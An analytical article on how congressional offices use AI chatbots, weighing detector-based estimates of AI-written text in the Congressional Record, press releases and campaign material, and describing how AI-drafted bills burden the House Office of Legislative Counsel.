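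Luna was wrong about the law, at least as she put it. The Post obtained the House's internal policies and concluded that neither the law nor House rules prohibit an office from using AI to edit, spell-check or write legislative materials. House guidance does forbid staff to finalize legislation with a chatbot, which may be what she had in mind, but a summary is not legislation. The Post wrote that the staffer's only mistake was to leave Claude's name on the work. Filing the summary without reading it was surely a more worrying mistake, because the next error might be a wrong number that looks normal.

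The office also had no duty to disclose that it had used AI. A late amendment to the same bill from Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, would require reports to Congress to disclose any use of generative AI in preparing them. Judging by the amendment's summary, the requirement would not apply to what Congress writes for itself.

### Do most staff use chatbots?

Luna defended her office by saying it was doing what everyone else does. The Post's interviews with more than two dozen members and staffers show that chatbot use has spread well beyond her office, though in very different ways.

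Sydney Broome, the press secretary who had Claude look up local reporters, is among the cautious staffers. She asks it for a reporter's email address but writes the email herself, and she considers using it for anything in her boss's name "kind of a bit of a gray area". Her limits resemble those at her college, where professors allowed AI for research but not for writing from scratch, and ran assignments through an AI detector. Congress has no such check, so Broome enforces her limits herself.

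A Republican aide told the reporters that he uses Copilot to write amendments to appropriations bills, which fund the government. This is close to what Luna denied doing, and it is riskier than having a chatbot write a summary because the words could become law. House rules generally bar such amendments from changing existing law or funding things that Congress has not authorized, so a chatbot's draft may read well and still be out of order. Lawyers in the House have found many other errors in AI-drafted bills. The aide may fix the drafts himself or send them to those lawyers, as the Rules Committee advises.

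Another Republican aide gave Claude far more material. He exported all his phone contacts and years of text messages into a personal account and had Claude build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, including what he had pitched, which pitches had worked and which exchanges had gone badly. When his boss wanted to do a television interview about surveillance law, Claude instantly found him a contact. The reporters presumably never agreed to this use of their messages. Because the account is his own, the aide can presumably take the database with him when he changes jobs.

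The same aide uses Claude to manage his office's communications budget, which pays for mail and ads to constituents, and says he hardly has to touch the data in Excel anymore. He knew he was not supposed to give a chatbot constituents' data but admitted he did not know all the rules.

A former senior Republican House staffer said that his office paid for ChatGPT as well as Claude and let aides decide for themselves what to do with either one. He said he didn't know whether they were following the rules: "We just had a free-for-all." A Democratic staffer wanted to feed a chatbot his boss's past statements so that it could write like the lawmaker. He had heard that another office had managed to do this.

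Rumors like that put pressure on stricter offices. A Republican press secretary in the same building thought it unfair that others had an advantage and said her office could "churn out so many op-eds" if it were more comfortable with AI. She had recently caught her own press assistant breaking the office's policy by using AI for something in the boss's voice. If she hadn't found out, the office would have counted as one that keeps AI out of such writing.

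These interviews are good evidence that the practices exist. They cover both parties, and several people described their own conduct in unflattering terms, which makes their accounts more believable. Anonymity probably helped them speak freely, but it also prevents anyone outside the Post from checking the details.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The reporters were looking for people with something to say about AI, and staffers who never use it have little to say. But people who break their office's rules have reason to keep quiet, so the interviews could either overstate or understate use. Even a random sample of 25 people would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. "Most staff" is also vague, because it could include someone who checks spelling once a month or someone who uses a chatbot all day.

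The House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses, and about half are in use. That would be roughly a third of House staff, based on the 2023 headcount of 9,247. This is less than a majority, but it leaves out staff who use only ChatGPT, Claude or another chatbot, and it may include some who seldom open Copilot. Luna could easily be right, but her staffer's mistake and two dozen interviews don't prove it.

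The time savings are even less certain. Broome's estimate of three or four hours is at most a tenth of a 40-hour week, which is plausible for someone who often looks up names and contacts. But it is one person's guess about her own work, and it is unclear whether she subtracted the time she spends checking Claude's answers. Not rereading the summary saved Luna's office a few seconds but led to two days of questions about who writes her legislation.

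## How much of the Congressional Record is written by AI

Congress publishes a lot of its writing, so anyone can test it with an AI detector, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Nicholas Decker used a detector called Pangram to check the entire Congressional Record and the full text of every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses, which began in 2023 and 2025. By this measure, AI largely wrote about 3% of floor speeches and 26% of Extensions of Remarks, the part of the Record for texts that House members submit without speaking them.

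The Extensions are a small part of the Record, with 756 pages from January through July 2026 against 9,609 pages of House and Senate proceedings, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). If Decker's rates held for those pages, a little under 5% of the whole Record would be largely AI-written. This figure is rough because Decker counted documents rather than pages, and the proceedings include votes and amendment texts as well as speeches. Decker also writes that 25% of "submitted documents" in the most recent three months were AI-generated, which presumably refers to the Extensions. As an estimate for the whole Record, 25% would be about five times too high.

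Members use the Extensions mainly for congratulations, commendations and editorials. A tribute to a retiring fire chief is an obvious task for a chatbot because it has to be warm and have the right dates, and nobody has to read it aloud. Decker found that most ceremonial texts were written either entirely by AI or entirely by humans. Floor speeches were more often a mixture, and counting the mixed ones almost doubled the apparent amount of AI in floor speeches.

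The executive branch may have a similar pattern. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) used Pangram to check ten sources of US and Chinese government documents. For early 2026, Pangram flagged an average of 10% of the text in *Military Review*, an Army journal, and 8% in news from the defense research agency DARPA. It found no sign of AI in news releases from the White House science office or in Federal Register documents about AI, which are closer to policymaking. But some of the samples were tiny, with only five White House releases for 2026.

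### Whether AI has changed speeches or bills

AI-written speeches in the Record are wordier than human ones, according to Decker. They use "we" more than "I" and are less specific in general, with fewer references to particular bills.

Decker also compared the ideology of AI-written and human-written texts. He had Claude rate how liberal or conservative each text was on five dimensions, including economic policy, social policy and the scope of the federal government. The ratings agreed well with DW-NOMINATE, a standard ideology score based on members' votes. Within both parties, AI-written texts were more socially progressive than human-written ones, by about 30% of the gap between the parties.

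This doesn't mean that chatbots are moving members to the left. Decker controlled for each member's ideology, but members and staff still choose which texts to give to a chatbot. An office that uses AI for a tribute to a local nurse but writes its own speech on abortion would produce the same result. Decker attributes the difference to this selection and to the models' own "woker" style. Claude, itself a language model, may also rate typical chatbot phrases as progressive. A cleaner test would have a chatbot and a staffer write speeches on the same topics for the same member, and ask people to rate them.

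The effect was smaller in bills and seemed to come from resolutions, which often just express an opinion or honor someone. Decker found no difference in substantive legislation. Members who used AI also didn't introduce more bills, once he accounted for how productive they already were.

Both tests could easily miss an effect. Lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel may completely rewrite a chatbot's draft before a member introduces the bill, so a reader of the published text would not see the draft or the extra work it caused the lawyers. The number of bills is also a poor measure of what an office achieves. Under Decker's article, a commenter from the POPVOX Foundation, which trains congressional staff, pointed out that AI could affect oversight, the quality of legislation and help for constituents without changing the number of bills.

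Decker has also withdrawn his finding that staff who moved between offices took their AI use with them, although his introduction still states it. The finding would have suggested that aides, not members, drive adoption. He had matched quarterly payroll records to the texts, but his statistical controls failed to remove the general increase in AI use over time, so almost any office that hired someone would seem to use more AI afterward. After fixing the mistake, he found no evidence that staff take their AI use with them.

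### How often detectors are wrong

Pangram divides a document into segments, classifies each one and reports what fraction of the text looks AI-generated. It is a neural network trained on examples of human and AI writing. Its developers repeatedly retrain it on the human texts that are hardest for it to classify, to reduce false positives, which are human-written texts labeled as AI-written. False negatives are AI-written texts that the detector misses. A stricter threshold for labeling text as AI-written reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

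*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram and three other detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI-written counterparts. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram in 2026 on 495 passages written before ChatGPT's release and found no false positives. These independent tests are useful because Pangram provided much of Decker's detection for free and helped fund Atkinson and O'Bryan's study.

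However, neither test included political speeches. Jabarian and Imas used news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and Epoch AI used blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Political speeches might be harder to classify because politicians relied on stock phrases long before chatbots did. Even for the genres Epoch AI tested, where it found no errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, far above the 0.01% (one in 10,000) that Pangram advertises.

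These differences matter because people still write most of what Congress publishes. Suppose AI wrote 5% of 10,000 texts, and a detector catches 90% of the AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It will flag 450 AI texts and 95 human ones, so about one in six flags is wrong. If the false positive rate is 0.01%, as Pangram says, only about one of the 451 flags is wrong.

That rate is the chance that Pangram will flag a human text, but people often mistake it for the chance that a flagged text is human. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, an essay by someone who runs a romance book community, makes this mistake and puts the chance that a flagged text is human at 1 in 10,000. In the example above, that chance would be about 1 in 450, and it would be higher in a collection with less AI writing, such as the Record of early 2023.

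False positives matter less for totals than for individuals. In the first example, the detector would flag 5.45% of the texts as AI-written, which is close to the true 5% because the 50 misses partly cancel out the 95 false alarms. But a member who gave one of those 95 speeches would be falsely accused. A detector may also wrongly flag the same members repeatedly if their speechwriters happen to write like a chatbot. Decker nonetheless published a list of the heaviest AI users in the current Congress.

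How often detectors miss AI-written text depends on how people use the chatbot. Epoch AI found that Pangram and two rivals, GPTZero and Originality.ai, caught almost every passage that a model wrote from a basic prompt. When the model read five passages by a particular author and imitated them, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of its passages. Some congressional staff want chatbots to imitate their boss's past statements in much the same way. AI-written text is therefore probably hardest to detect when it comes from the offices that put the most effort into their chatbot's style.

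### Why another detector found more AI in floor speeches

Gillham (2026), in *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, found much higher figures for floor speeches than Decker did. Gillham is the founder of Originality.ai, which sells the AI detector used in the study. The study covers all 21,388 floor remarks of more than 100 words that members made between January 1, 2025 and August 17, 2026. The detector classified 8.4% of the 2025 remarks and 12.2% of the 2026 remarks as likely AI.

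The rates for 2026 were 14.8% in the House and 6.6% in the Senate. Of the 270 members who had made at least ten of these remarks in 2026, 80 had none flagged and 25 had more than 40% flagged.

Gillham's figure differs from Decker's 3% partly because they counted different things. Decker's data go back to 2023, when far fewer offices used chatbots. Gillham left out short remarks, many of which are procedural phrases nobody would need a chatbot to write. Decker's 3% includes only speeches that AI largely wrote, while Gillham counted any speech for which the detector's confidence was at least 50%.

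The detectors differ too. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of the 495 human passages, or about 4%. Sixteen of the 19 were fiction, where its false positive rate was 10%, compared with about 1% for blogs and scientific writing. If Originality.ai catches 90% of AI-written speeches, the true share for 2026 would be nearly 13% with a false positive rate of 1%, and between 9% and 10% with a rate of 4%. With a rate of 10%, it would be below 3%, about the same as Decker's figure. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the false positive rate for speeches in Congress is closer to the rate for blogs or the rate for fiction.

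In Gillham's results, the detector flagged only 3.1% of Senate remarks in 2025, so its false positive rate for Senate speeches can't be much above 3%. The rate could be higher in the House, where members give many short tributes, but false positives alone would not explain why the flagged share rose so much between years. It seems plausible that AI wrote or heavily shaped around a tenth of the longer floor speeches in 2026, though running Pangram on the same speeches would give a more reliable answer.

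Running the detector on speeches from before ChatGPT would have been a simple check, since nearly everything it flagged there would be a false positive. The first version of Gillham's study, published in August 2026, went back to 2020, but the September update dropped the earlier years while scoring about four times as many floor speeches.

Gillham found no member who disclosed using AI to draft a speech, but two senators mentioned using it for something else. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said Google's Gemma had made up an allegation about her, and John Cornyn of Texas said he had asked "my friendly AI assistant" before presenting material about parole programs.

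### The same test on British and Swedish texts

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) used texts from before modern chatbots as a check. They had a model summarize written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from Sweden's, and then had models write new texts from the summaries, as a politician's aide might. A classifier learned from both sets of texts to give each common word and pair of words a weight, positive if it was typical of the AI versions and negative if it was typical of the human ones. It labels a new text AI-written if the weights add up to zero or more. Anyone can see which words led to a result, which is not possible with Pangram.

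The classifier flagged 0.13% of British statements from 2021 and 2.1% of those from the first four months of 2026. Suvanto and colleagues then ran it on each paragraph separately and counted a statement if at least one paragraph looked AI-written. This raised the figures to 2.4% for 2021 and 15.5% for 2026. In Sweden, the share in the latest session was 6.5% by whole text and 9.4% by paragraph.

With the same classifier and the same statements, the British figure for 2026 was about seven times higher under one rule than under the other, a larger difference than the one between Decker and Gillham. A headline about the share of "AI-written" speeches therefore means little without the rule for how much of a speech AI had to write. After subtracting the false positives expected from the 2021 results, about 13% of the British statements from 2026 still had at least one paragraph that looked AI-written.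 Suvanto and colleagues found no text in either country that disclosed AI use.

### Dashes and favorite words in press releases

Some researchers look for traces of chatbot use across thousands of texts rather than classifying each one. Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted em dashes without spaces around them in 146,239 press releases from 480 House and Senate offices between 2021 and 2025. Chatbots have a reputation for overusing em dashes, and most keyboards have no key for them. Czuma excluded dashes with spaces because Associated Press style, which is common in press writing, calls for spaces.

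The dashes stayed at 0.10 to 0.12 per 1,000 characters for four years, then jumped to 0.22 in 2025. The share of releases with at least one rose from 14.7% in 2024 to 24.8% in 2025. Hyphens did not become rarer, so software was probably not just converting them into dashes. New members alone did not cause the increase, because it also appeared in the 224 offices that published releases every year.

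The increase in dashes could also have come from the new Congress and administration that began in January 2025, when offices may have hired staff who wrote differently. Dash use nearly doubled in both parties, though, so a change in political control is a less likely cause. The study also failed a check that Czuma set in advance. Press releases often open with a city and a dash, and the software that removed these openings left a dash behind in about 5% of releases, above the 2% limit. This probably made little difference, because most of the leftover dashes had spaces and they were more common in 2021 than in 2025. Czuma still calls the link to AI exploratory.

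No one can tell from dashes how many releases AI wrote. If chatbots caused the whole increase, they added a dash to about one in ten releases that would otherwise have had none. But chatbots also write releases without dashes, and people can pick up the habit of using dashes from reading AI text.

Counting words that chatbots overuse has the same problem. "Unwavering" and similar words became more common in House speeches, particularly in tributes, but their use fell somewhat in 2025, probably because newer models tend to use different words. Czuma found that "underscore" and other words that chatbots overuse began to spread in press releases in 2023 and 2024, before the dashes did. A change in how often one marker appears can therefore reflect a change in the models rather than in how many people use them.

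*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by estimating the mix of human and AI writing that best fits a whole collection of texts. It puts the AI share at nearly 14% for United Nations press releases by late 2024 and at up to 24% for corporate ones. The share in congressional press releases could plausibly be similar, since they do much the same job. Government websites seem to contain far less AI text. Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI on 0.76% of .gov pages in early 2026, compared with 0.41% five years earlier, when almost all such detections must have been false positives.

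Campaign texts fall in between. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) covers websites, posts on X and emails from candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025. Pangram flagged 7.6% of nearly 30,000 text samples as wholly or partly AI-written. The rate was lowest for emails, at 3.7%. Incumbents' campaigns used about 20% less AI than challengers', perhaps because incumbents already had people to write for them. Only one website disclosed that it contained AI-generated content.

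### What policymakers say about their own use

If people answer honestly, surveys can capture uses of AI that detectors miss, such as a press secretary asking Claude for a list of newspapers or a senator asking ChatGPT about Medicaid. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Axios, April 2026) reported on a survey by the consulting firm Penta Group in which six in ten policymakers said they used AI at least once a day. They were most likely to use it for background research (42%) and for writing and editing (40%). About 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025.

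The 60% figure for daily AI use covers all 2,060 participants, who included people in the administration and federal agencies as well as Congress, so the figure for congressional staff alone may differ. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) also lists "key opinion formers" among the participants and dates the survey to between February 3 and April 20. Axios' *AI+ Government*, a newsletter version of the story, called all the participants "senior staffers". Senior staff may use AI quite differently from the recent graduates who write many of Congress's letters and press releases.

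Other surveys of Washington are even less specific. According to the headline of a release on Agility PR Solutions (2026), 96% of the city's policy insiders use AI daily. The text gives 96% as the share who use it "personally or professionally", without specifying how often, and the group includes advocates as well as policymakers.

In the Penta survey, 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats used AI daily, while 5% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats avoided it entirely at work. In Gillham's count of floor speeches for 2026, the detector also flagged a larger share of Republicans' remarks: 19.3% compared with 10.8% for Democrats in the House, and 9.6% compared with 3.3% in the Senate. Republican campaigns also used slightly more AI than Democratic ones in Gueorguieva and colleagues' data, a difference of about 5%.

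House spending records show the opposite pattern, with Democratic offices spending $54,165 on identifiable AI tools and Republican offices $15,782, according to a CNBC analysis reported by The Next Web. But these records are a poor measure of how much anyone uses AI, because they leave out free accounts and tools that offices get as part of a larger software package. Democrats may simply be more willing to pay for AI from their office budgets. Quartz (2026) gives CNBC's total for the House as at least $113,740 in the year to March 2026, or about $260 per member, roughly the price of one ChatGPT subscription.

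The spending records are more useful for showing growth. POPVOX's *expenditure trend scan* found $156,693 in House spending on AI software between January 2025 and March 2026. About 45% of it came in the first three months of 2026, although some of that may be for annual subscriptions that offices buy at the start of the year.

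## AI-drafted bills at the House Office of Legislative Counsel

Decker tested only published bills, but Politico's Owen Dahlkamp reported on August 17, 2026, that AI-written drafts sent to the House Office of Legislative Counsel were straining the office. He interviewed eight current and former officials who have dealt with the office in their work. One person who has advised it on technology said that its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write the bills themselves, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

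This is one anonymous person's estimate, and no record of hours supports it. But Warren Burke, who heads the office, had made a similar point in March 2026. He wrote in testimony about the office's budget that text from outside the office, whether produced by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. Four congressional staffers who work on drafting also told Politico that AI use was becoming routine in the House, and one called it "absolutely terrifying".

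### From an idea to statutory text

A bill usually begins with a problem that a member wants to solve. A staffer brings the problem to the Office of Legislative Counsel in person or by phone, letter or email (Congressional Research Service, *Office of Legislative Counsel*). The office dates from 1919. Ballou (2020), who led it from 2016 to 2024, told House appropriators that it serves members of all political views and keeps its work for each confidential.

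The request goes to an attorney who specializes in that area of law and begins by asking questions. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) lists the main ones: whom the policy applies to, who will carry it out, what happens to people who ignore it, when it takes effect and how it fits with existing law. Some ideas don't need a bill, because a statute already covers the problem or it would be easier to persuade an agency to enforce the law differently. If the member needs a bill, the attorney decides whether it should stand alone or amend an existing statute, writes a draft and revises it with the staffer.

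Most of this work never becomes public. In the 118th Congress (2023–2024), the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for each of the 10,564 that members introduced, according to *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025). It also prepared 21,484 amendments, 46% more than eight years earlier.

AI usually enters the process at the first step, when a staffer asks Claude or ChatGPT for a bill and sends the result to the attorney instead of describing the problem. People outside Congress also draft bills this way. Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying* quotes one of Politico's sources as saying that outside organizations are "going to Claude or ChatGPT to draft the legislative language itself". Lobbyists and advocacy groups have long given congressional offices draft bills, but they used to need someone who could write them. Now a member office may forward a bill that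 an outside group generated with a chatbot.

A complete AI draft takes an attorney longer than a blank page, probably because it already contains policy choices that the member's office may not have noticed. Suppose the draft limits a program to businesses with fewer than 50 employees. The attorney has to find out whether the member wants that limit, and the staffer may not know, because the number came from the chatbot. The attorney still needs the usual conversation about what the bill should do, and has to analyze the draft as well. A two-line email asking for help for small businesses would have been quicker to handle.

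An AI draft can also avoid legal review altogether. In early 2025 the office set up its first "formatting only" track, which puts a client's existing bill text into the right format without a lawyer checking what it says. Burke introduced the track to save time, since some members don't want a full review, and told appropriators that it frees attorneys for the members who do. It would suit a member who introduces a bill to make a point and doesn't expect it to pass. However, a chatbot's bill formatted this way would look just as professional as one an attorney had spent a week on.

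### Small errors that change what a bill does

Ballou told Politico that AI has trouble choosing the right form for a benefit, which could be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. If a member wants to give families $1,000 toward child care, a $1,000 tax credit would take that amount off a family's tax bill. A $1,000 deduction would instead lower the family's taxable income by $1,000, which saves $220 at a 22% rate. An exclusion keeps certain income, such as money an employer pays toward child care, out of taxable income from the start, and excluding $1,000 would also save $220 in income tax.

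A family that owes $300 in tax would get $300 from an ordinary $1,000 credit and the full $1,000 from a refundable one, which pays out the amount left over after the tax is covered. A grant could also reach families who owe no tax, but an agency would have to run it and Congress would usually have to fund it separately. Politicians call most of these "tax breaks" or "help for families". A staffer who uses those words in a prompt leaves the choice to the chatbot, which can change the benefit by $780 per family.

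Definitions cause similar trouble. Another person who works with the office gave Politico the example of a bill that defines "state" as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal program. The office's drafting guide uses nearly the same example in its list of questions for members. Members sometimes want to leave DC out, but someone has to make that choice.

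The verb in a definition can change what a bill covers. If a bill says that "State" *means* the 50 states, the term covers nothing else, but if it says that "State" *includes* DC, the term may cover other places too. Because "includes" already leaves a definition open, the office considers "includes, but is not limited to" redundant. It also warns that using the phrase in some places could lead a reader to infer a limit wherever it is missing. The phrase is common in contracts, so a chatbot will probably use it often, and an attorney then has to remove it.

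The third kind of error Politico described is the wrong citation. Some of these may be hallucinations, but a real citation can also be wrong in a bill. The United States Code arranges federal law by subject in numbered titles. Congress has enacted some titles as law in their own right, and a bill should amend those directly. The other titles restate older statutes, which remain the law, so a bill has to amend the statutes instead. For example, the right to family leave appears in the Code at 29 U.S.C. 2612, but a bill to change it has to amend section 102 of the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993. A chatbot could easily use the Code citation, because lawyers and websites use it so often.

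The official copy of that 1993 statute also doesn't show later amendments. A chatbot that relies on it might draft a bill that strikes words no longer in the law. The House's lawyers keep updated compilations to avoid this, and the Government Publishing Office posts some of them online.

Another error is easy to make when a bill adds text to an older law. Under the drafting guide, the new text has to read as if it had always been there, so "this Act" refers to the older law. If a chatbot drafted a new paragraph for the Family and Medical Leave Act telling the Labor Department to issue rules within 180 days of the enactment of "this Act", the deadline would have passed in the summer of 1993. Most staffers would miss the error because the sentence looks correct.

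Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, told Politico that incorrect references would put "thousands of bugs into our legal system". Many mistakes would have to get past many lawyers for that to happen, so his comment is better read as a warning about what could happen without them. Citation errors should also become rarer as chatbots get better at looking up current law before they write. Choosing between a tax credit and a deduction is harder to automate because it depends on what the member wants, which no database contains, although a chatbot could ask the member, as the attorneys do.

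### Burke's two growth figures

Politico illustrated the strain on the office with a 72% rise in requests for legislation. That figure, from Burke's April 2025 testimony, is correct but covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress, when the office received 5,623 requests, up from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. Gizmodo wrongly presented it as the increase for all of 2025. According to The Next Web, Burke's March 2026 testimony put the rise over the first 13 months at 5.7%.

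| Period | 118th Congress (from January 2023) | 119th Congress (from January 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

If Burke counted requests the same way both times, the office had a very busy start and then slightly less demand than in the previous Congress. The first 60 days brought 24% of the 13-month total, compared with 15% two years earlier. Members always bring back old bills at the start of a Congress, because any bill that hasn't become law dies when the previous Congress ends. In 2025 they may have asked for their old bills sooner. The number of bills they introduced in those 60 days rose by 39%, much less than the number of requests.

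AI does not explain this pattern well. Chatbots spread through Congress during 2025, so if they were producing many new requests, the gap between the two Congresses should have widened over the year, but it narrowed. The government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025, may have reduced requests, but it lasted only six weeks.

The longer history also points to other causes. Not counting resolutions, House members introduced 6,536 bills in the 114th Congress (2015 and 2016) and 9,709 in the 117th (2021 and 2022), a rise of 49%. ChatGPT came out only five weeks before the 117th ended. The total rose another 9% in the next Congress. Congress has also had another reason to ask for careful drafting since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel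 After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the AI drafts as part of a much older decline in Congress's capacity.

The office's workload depends on how long each request takes as well as how many arrive, and Burke and Politico's sources say AI makes requests take longer. For example, 1,000 requests that need five hours each would take 5,000 hours. If 100 of them came with a chatbot's draft and took ten hours instead, the total would rise to 5,500 hours. Neither of Burke's growth figures would show this 10% increase, because the number of requests would be the same.

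So there is little reason to attribute the 72%, or even the 5.7%, to AI, but it could be adding a good deal of work. In March, Burke still expected the increase to come, writing that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". The 13-month count ended in early February 2026, half a year before Politico's article, and a lot may have changed in between. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and its first 60 days will allow a fairer comparison with 2025. A count of requests that came with a ready-made draft would be even more useful, since the office could record that without knowing which drafts a chatbot wrote.

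### More lawyers with less experience

The office grew from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 68 in 2024, an increase of 45%, while the number of bills introduced per Congress rose 43%. By that rough measure, hiring has kept up with demand. The office had 73 attorneys in April 2025 and 78 by the time of Burke's 2026 testimony.

The attorneys' average time in the job fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025. Burke's percentages imply that the number with less than ten years of service grew from about 19 to about 41, while the number with at least 30 years fell from about nine to about seven. The veterans both write the hardest bills and train the newcomers, a problem Burke calls the "training bottleneck". In 2025 the office tried to ease it by rehiring four former attorneys, who needed no training and could teach others.

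Chatbot drafts are especially awkward for an office in this position. An attorney with 30 years in tax law may see at a glance that a bill uses a deduction where it needs a credit, but a second-year attorney has to look it up or ask the veteran, who is already busy. Because chatbots write fluent legal prose, their mistakes are probably harder for a beginner to spot than those of a staffer who has plainly never written a bill.

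Attorneys teach staffers how legislation works mainly by drafting alongside them, and Burke told appropriators in 2025 that the workload already left too little time for this. A staffer who gets a bill from a chatbot misses some of that teaching and is less able to judge the next AI draft.

### The Comparative Print Suite

The House has had its own software for checking bills, the Comparative Print Suite, since October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. It shows how a bill would change current law. This is hard to see from the bill itself, which may only contain instructions to strike one word and insert another in a statute it doesn't print. Tom Graves, then a Republican representative from Georgia, pointed out that a single line could strike 100 pages of law without a member knowing what was on them, according to Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills* (2019).

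House committees have had to show such changes since 1929 for every bill they send to the floor. For large bills, experts spent weeks carrying out thousands of amendments by hand. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz describe how they automated this work in *Executing United States Bills into Law* (2023). They collected 284,094 amending phrases from 28,014 bills and found that, excluding quotations and numbers, 130 words such as "striking", "inserting" and "paragraph" made up 97.3% of the language. The vocabulary was small enough that they could write a formal grammar for it.

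The program first searches a bill for phrases such as "is amended". If it finds an instruction to amend section 983(f)(8) of title 18 by striking "or" at the end of subparagraph (C), for example, it turns the words before "is amended" into an address in the law and the words after into a command, like a line of computer code. It then fetches that section from a database, carries out the command and displays the result. If the command is to strike the word "President" and the section contains that word three times, the program issues a warning or an error, because a drafter who meant all three should have written "each place it appears".

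Hershowitz told Politico that the suite was the first AI tool in the House and that "there's no hallucinations". Although Hershowitz helped build the suite, its design supports the claim about hallucinations. The program follows fixed rules and returns an error when they don't apply, whereas a language model always produces some likely continuation.

However, it often can't complete an amendment. In a run on the bills of the 117th Congress, it parsed 94.5% of 194,151 amendments but completed only 69%. In about 12% of cases it could not find the cited law, mostly because the database was incomplete. In another 11% the text it found didn't match the amendment, for instance because the words to be struck weren't there. The database has probably improved since then, but an error message could still mean that a chatbot invented a section, that a human made a typo or that the House's database lacks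 the statute.

The suite would catch many of the citation errors in an AI draft, along with instructions to strike words that Congress removed years ago. It could not catch the wrong kind of tax break or a definition that leaves out DC, because it can still carry out amendments containing those errors. A staffer might notice them when reading the result, which shows the new words in place in the law.

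Few staffers can run this check. According to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026), all House staff can compare two versions of a bill, but only a little over 400, less than 5% of the 2023 headcount, can upload a text and see how it would change current law. Access requires only an on-demand online course, so the House could easily ask anyone who drafts with a chatbot to take it. More than 70 Senate staff from member, committee and leadership offices have joined a pilot. A separate Library of Congress program, also in a pilot, finds bills with similar text, which might save an attorney from reworking a chatbot's version of a bill that a colleague had already drafted well.

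### The lawyers' own use of AI

Burke has organized a group of staff to evaluate Microsoft Copilot, which the House had authorized, for tasks such as legal research. Charlotte Lee of the software company Granicus, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI while the lawyers who have to fix the results "can't use [commercially available] AI". She called this "a complete incongruency". Her account and Burke's could both be true if only the test group has Copilot.

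The office has good reason to be cautious, because it holds confidential drafts from rival members and a leak to the wrong side would damage the trust it depends on. But research is a sensible place to start using AI. An attorney who asks Copilot which statutes mention family leave can check the answer in the U.S. Code and knows enough to notice what is missing.

The House Office of Legislative Counsel has little money for experiments. Wilson (2026) proposed to House appropriators a one-year, $650,000 technology fund for eight offices that support Congress. The Office of Legislative Counsel would get $50,000, which would matter because it spends 93% of its budget on staff. In May, the House Appropriations Committee approved a 2027 funding bill that would cut legislative branch spending, excluding the Senate, by 1.7%. The full House had not voted on it by July 30, according to the Congressional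 Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

### Whether Congress should draft with AI

The most ambitious use of AI drafting in the House so far comes from the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House Republicans. In January 2026 it published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, prepared with a tool that House Budget Chairman Jodey Arrington called the "Byrd Bot". According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the group built the bot to search documents and generate text that complies with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which requires each provision of a reconciliation bill to affect the budget. Reconciliation bills need only a simple majority in the Senate instead of 60 votes. The group also hoped the bot would "preempt Democrat challenges".

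This is a better job for AI than writing a bill from a one-line prompt. The task is narrow, the bot has past decisions to work from, and its answers can be checked against the Senate parliamentarian's advice on whether a provision breaks the rule. A staffer could use it to rule out hopeless ideas before a lawyer reviews them. But a provision can satisfy the Byrd Rule and still give the money to the wrong people, so the text would need the same legal review as any other.

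Another argument for AI drafting is fairness. Large trade associations can pay law firms to write the bills they want, which small charities can't afford. New members of Congress similarly lack the expert staff that committee chairs have. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws* notes that these tools appeal to policymakers who are not lawyers or experts in the subject. One such policymaker, Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives, uses the tools especially to summarize bills and explain them to the public.

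Critics mostly object to letting a chatbot write the law itself. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told Politico that AI is good for many things but can't draft legislation "that you would want to enact into law". This is surely too strong for the simplest bills, such as one naming a post office, which follows a fixed formula and requires little more than the address and the name. Schuman's view is more convincing for bills on taxes or health care, though it is a judgment about today's tools, which are improving fast. The office could easily test it by having a chatbot and an attorney each draft bills for 50 old requests, then asking other attorneys to mark the errors without knowing who wrote which.

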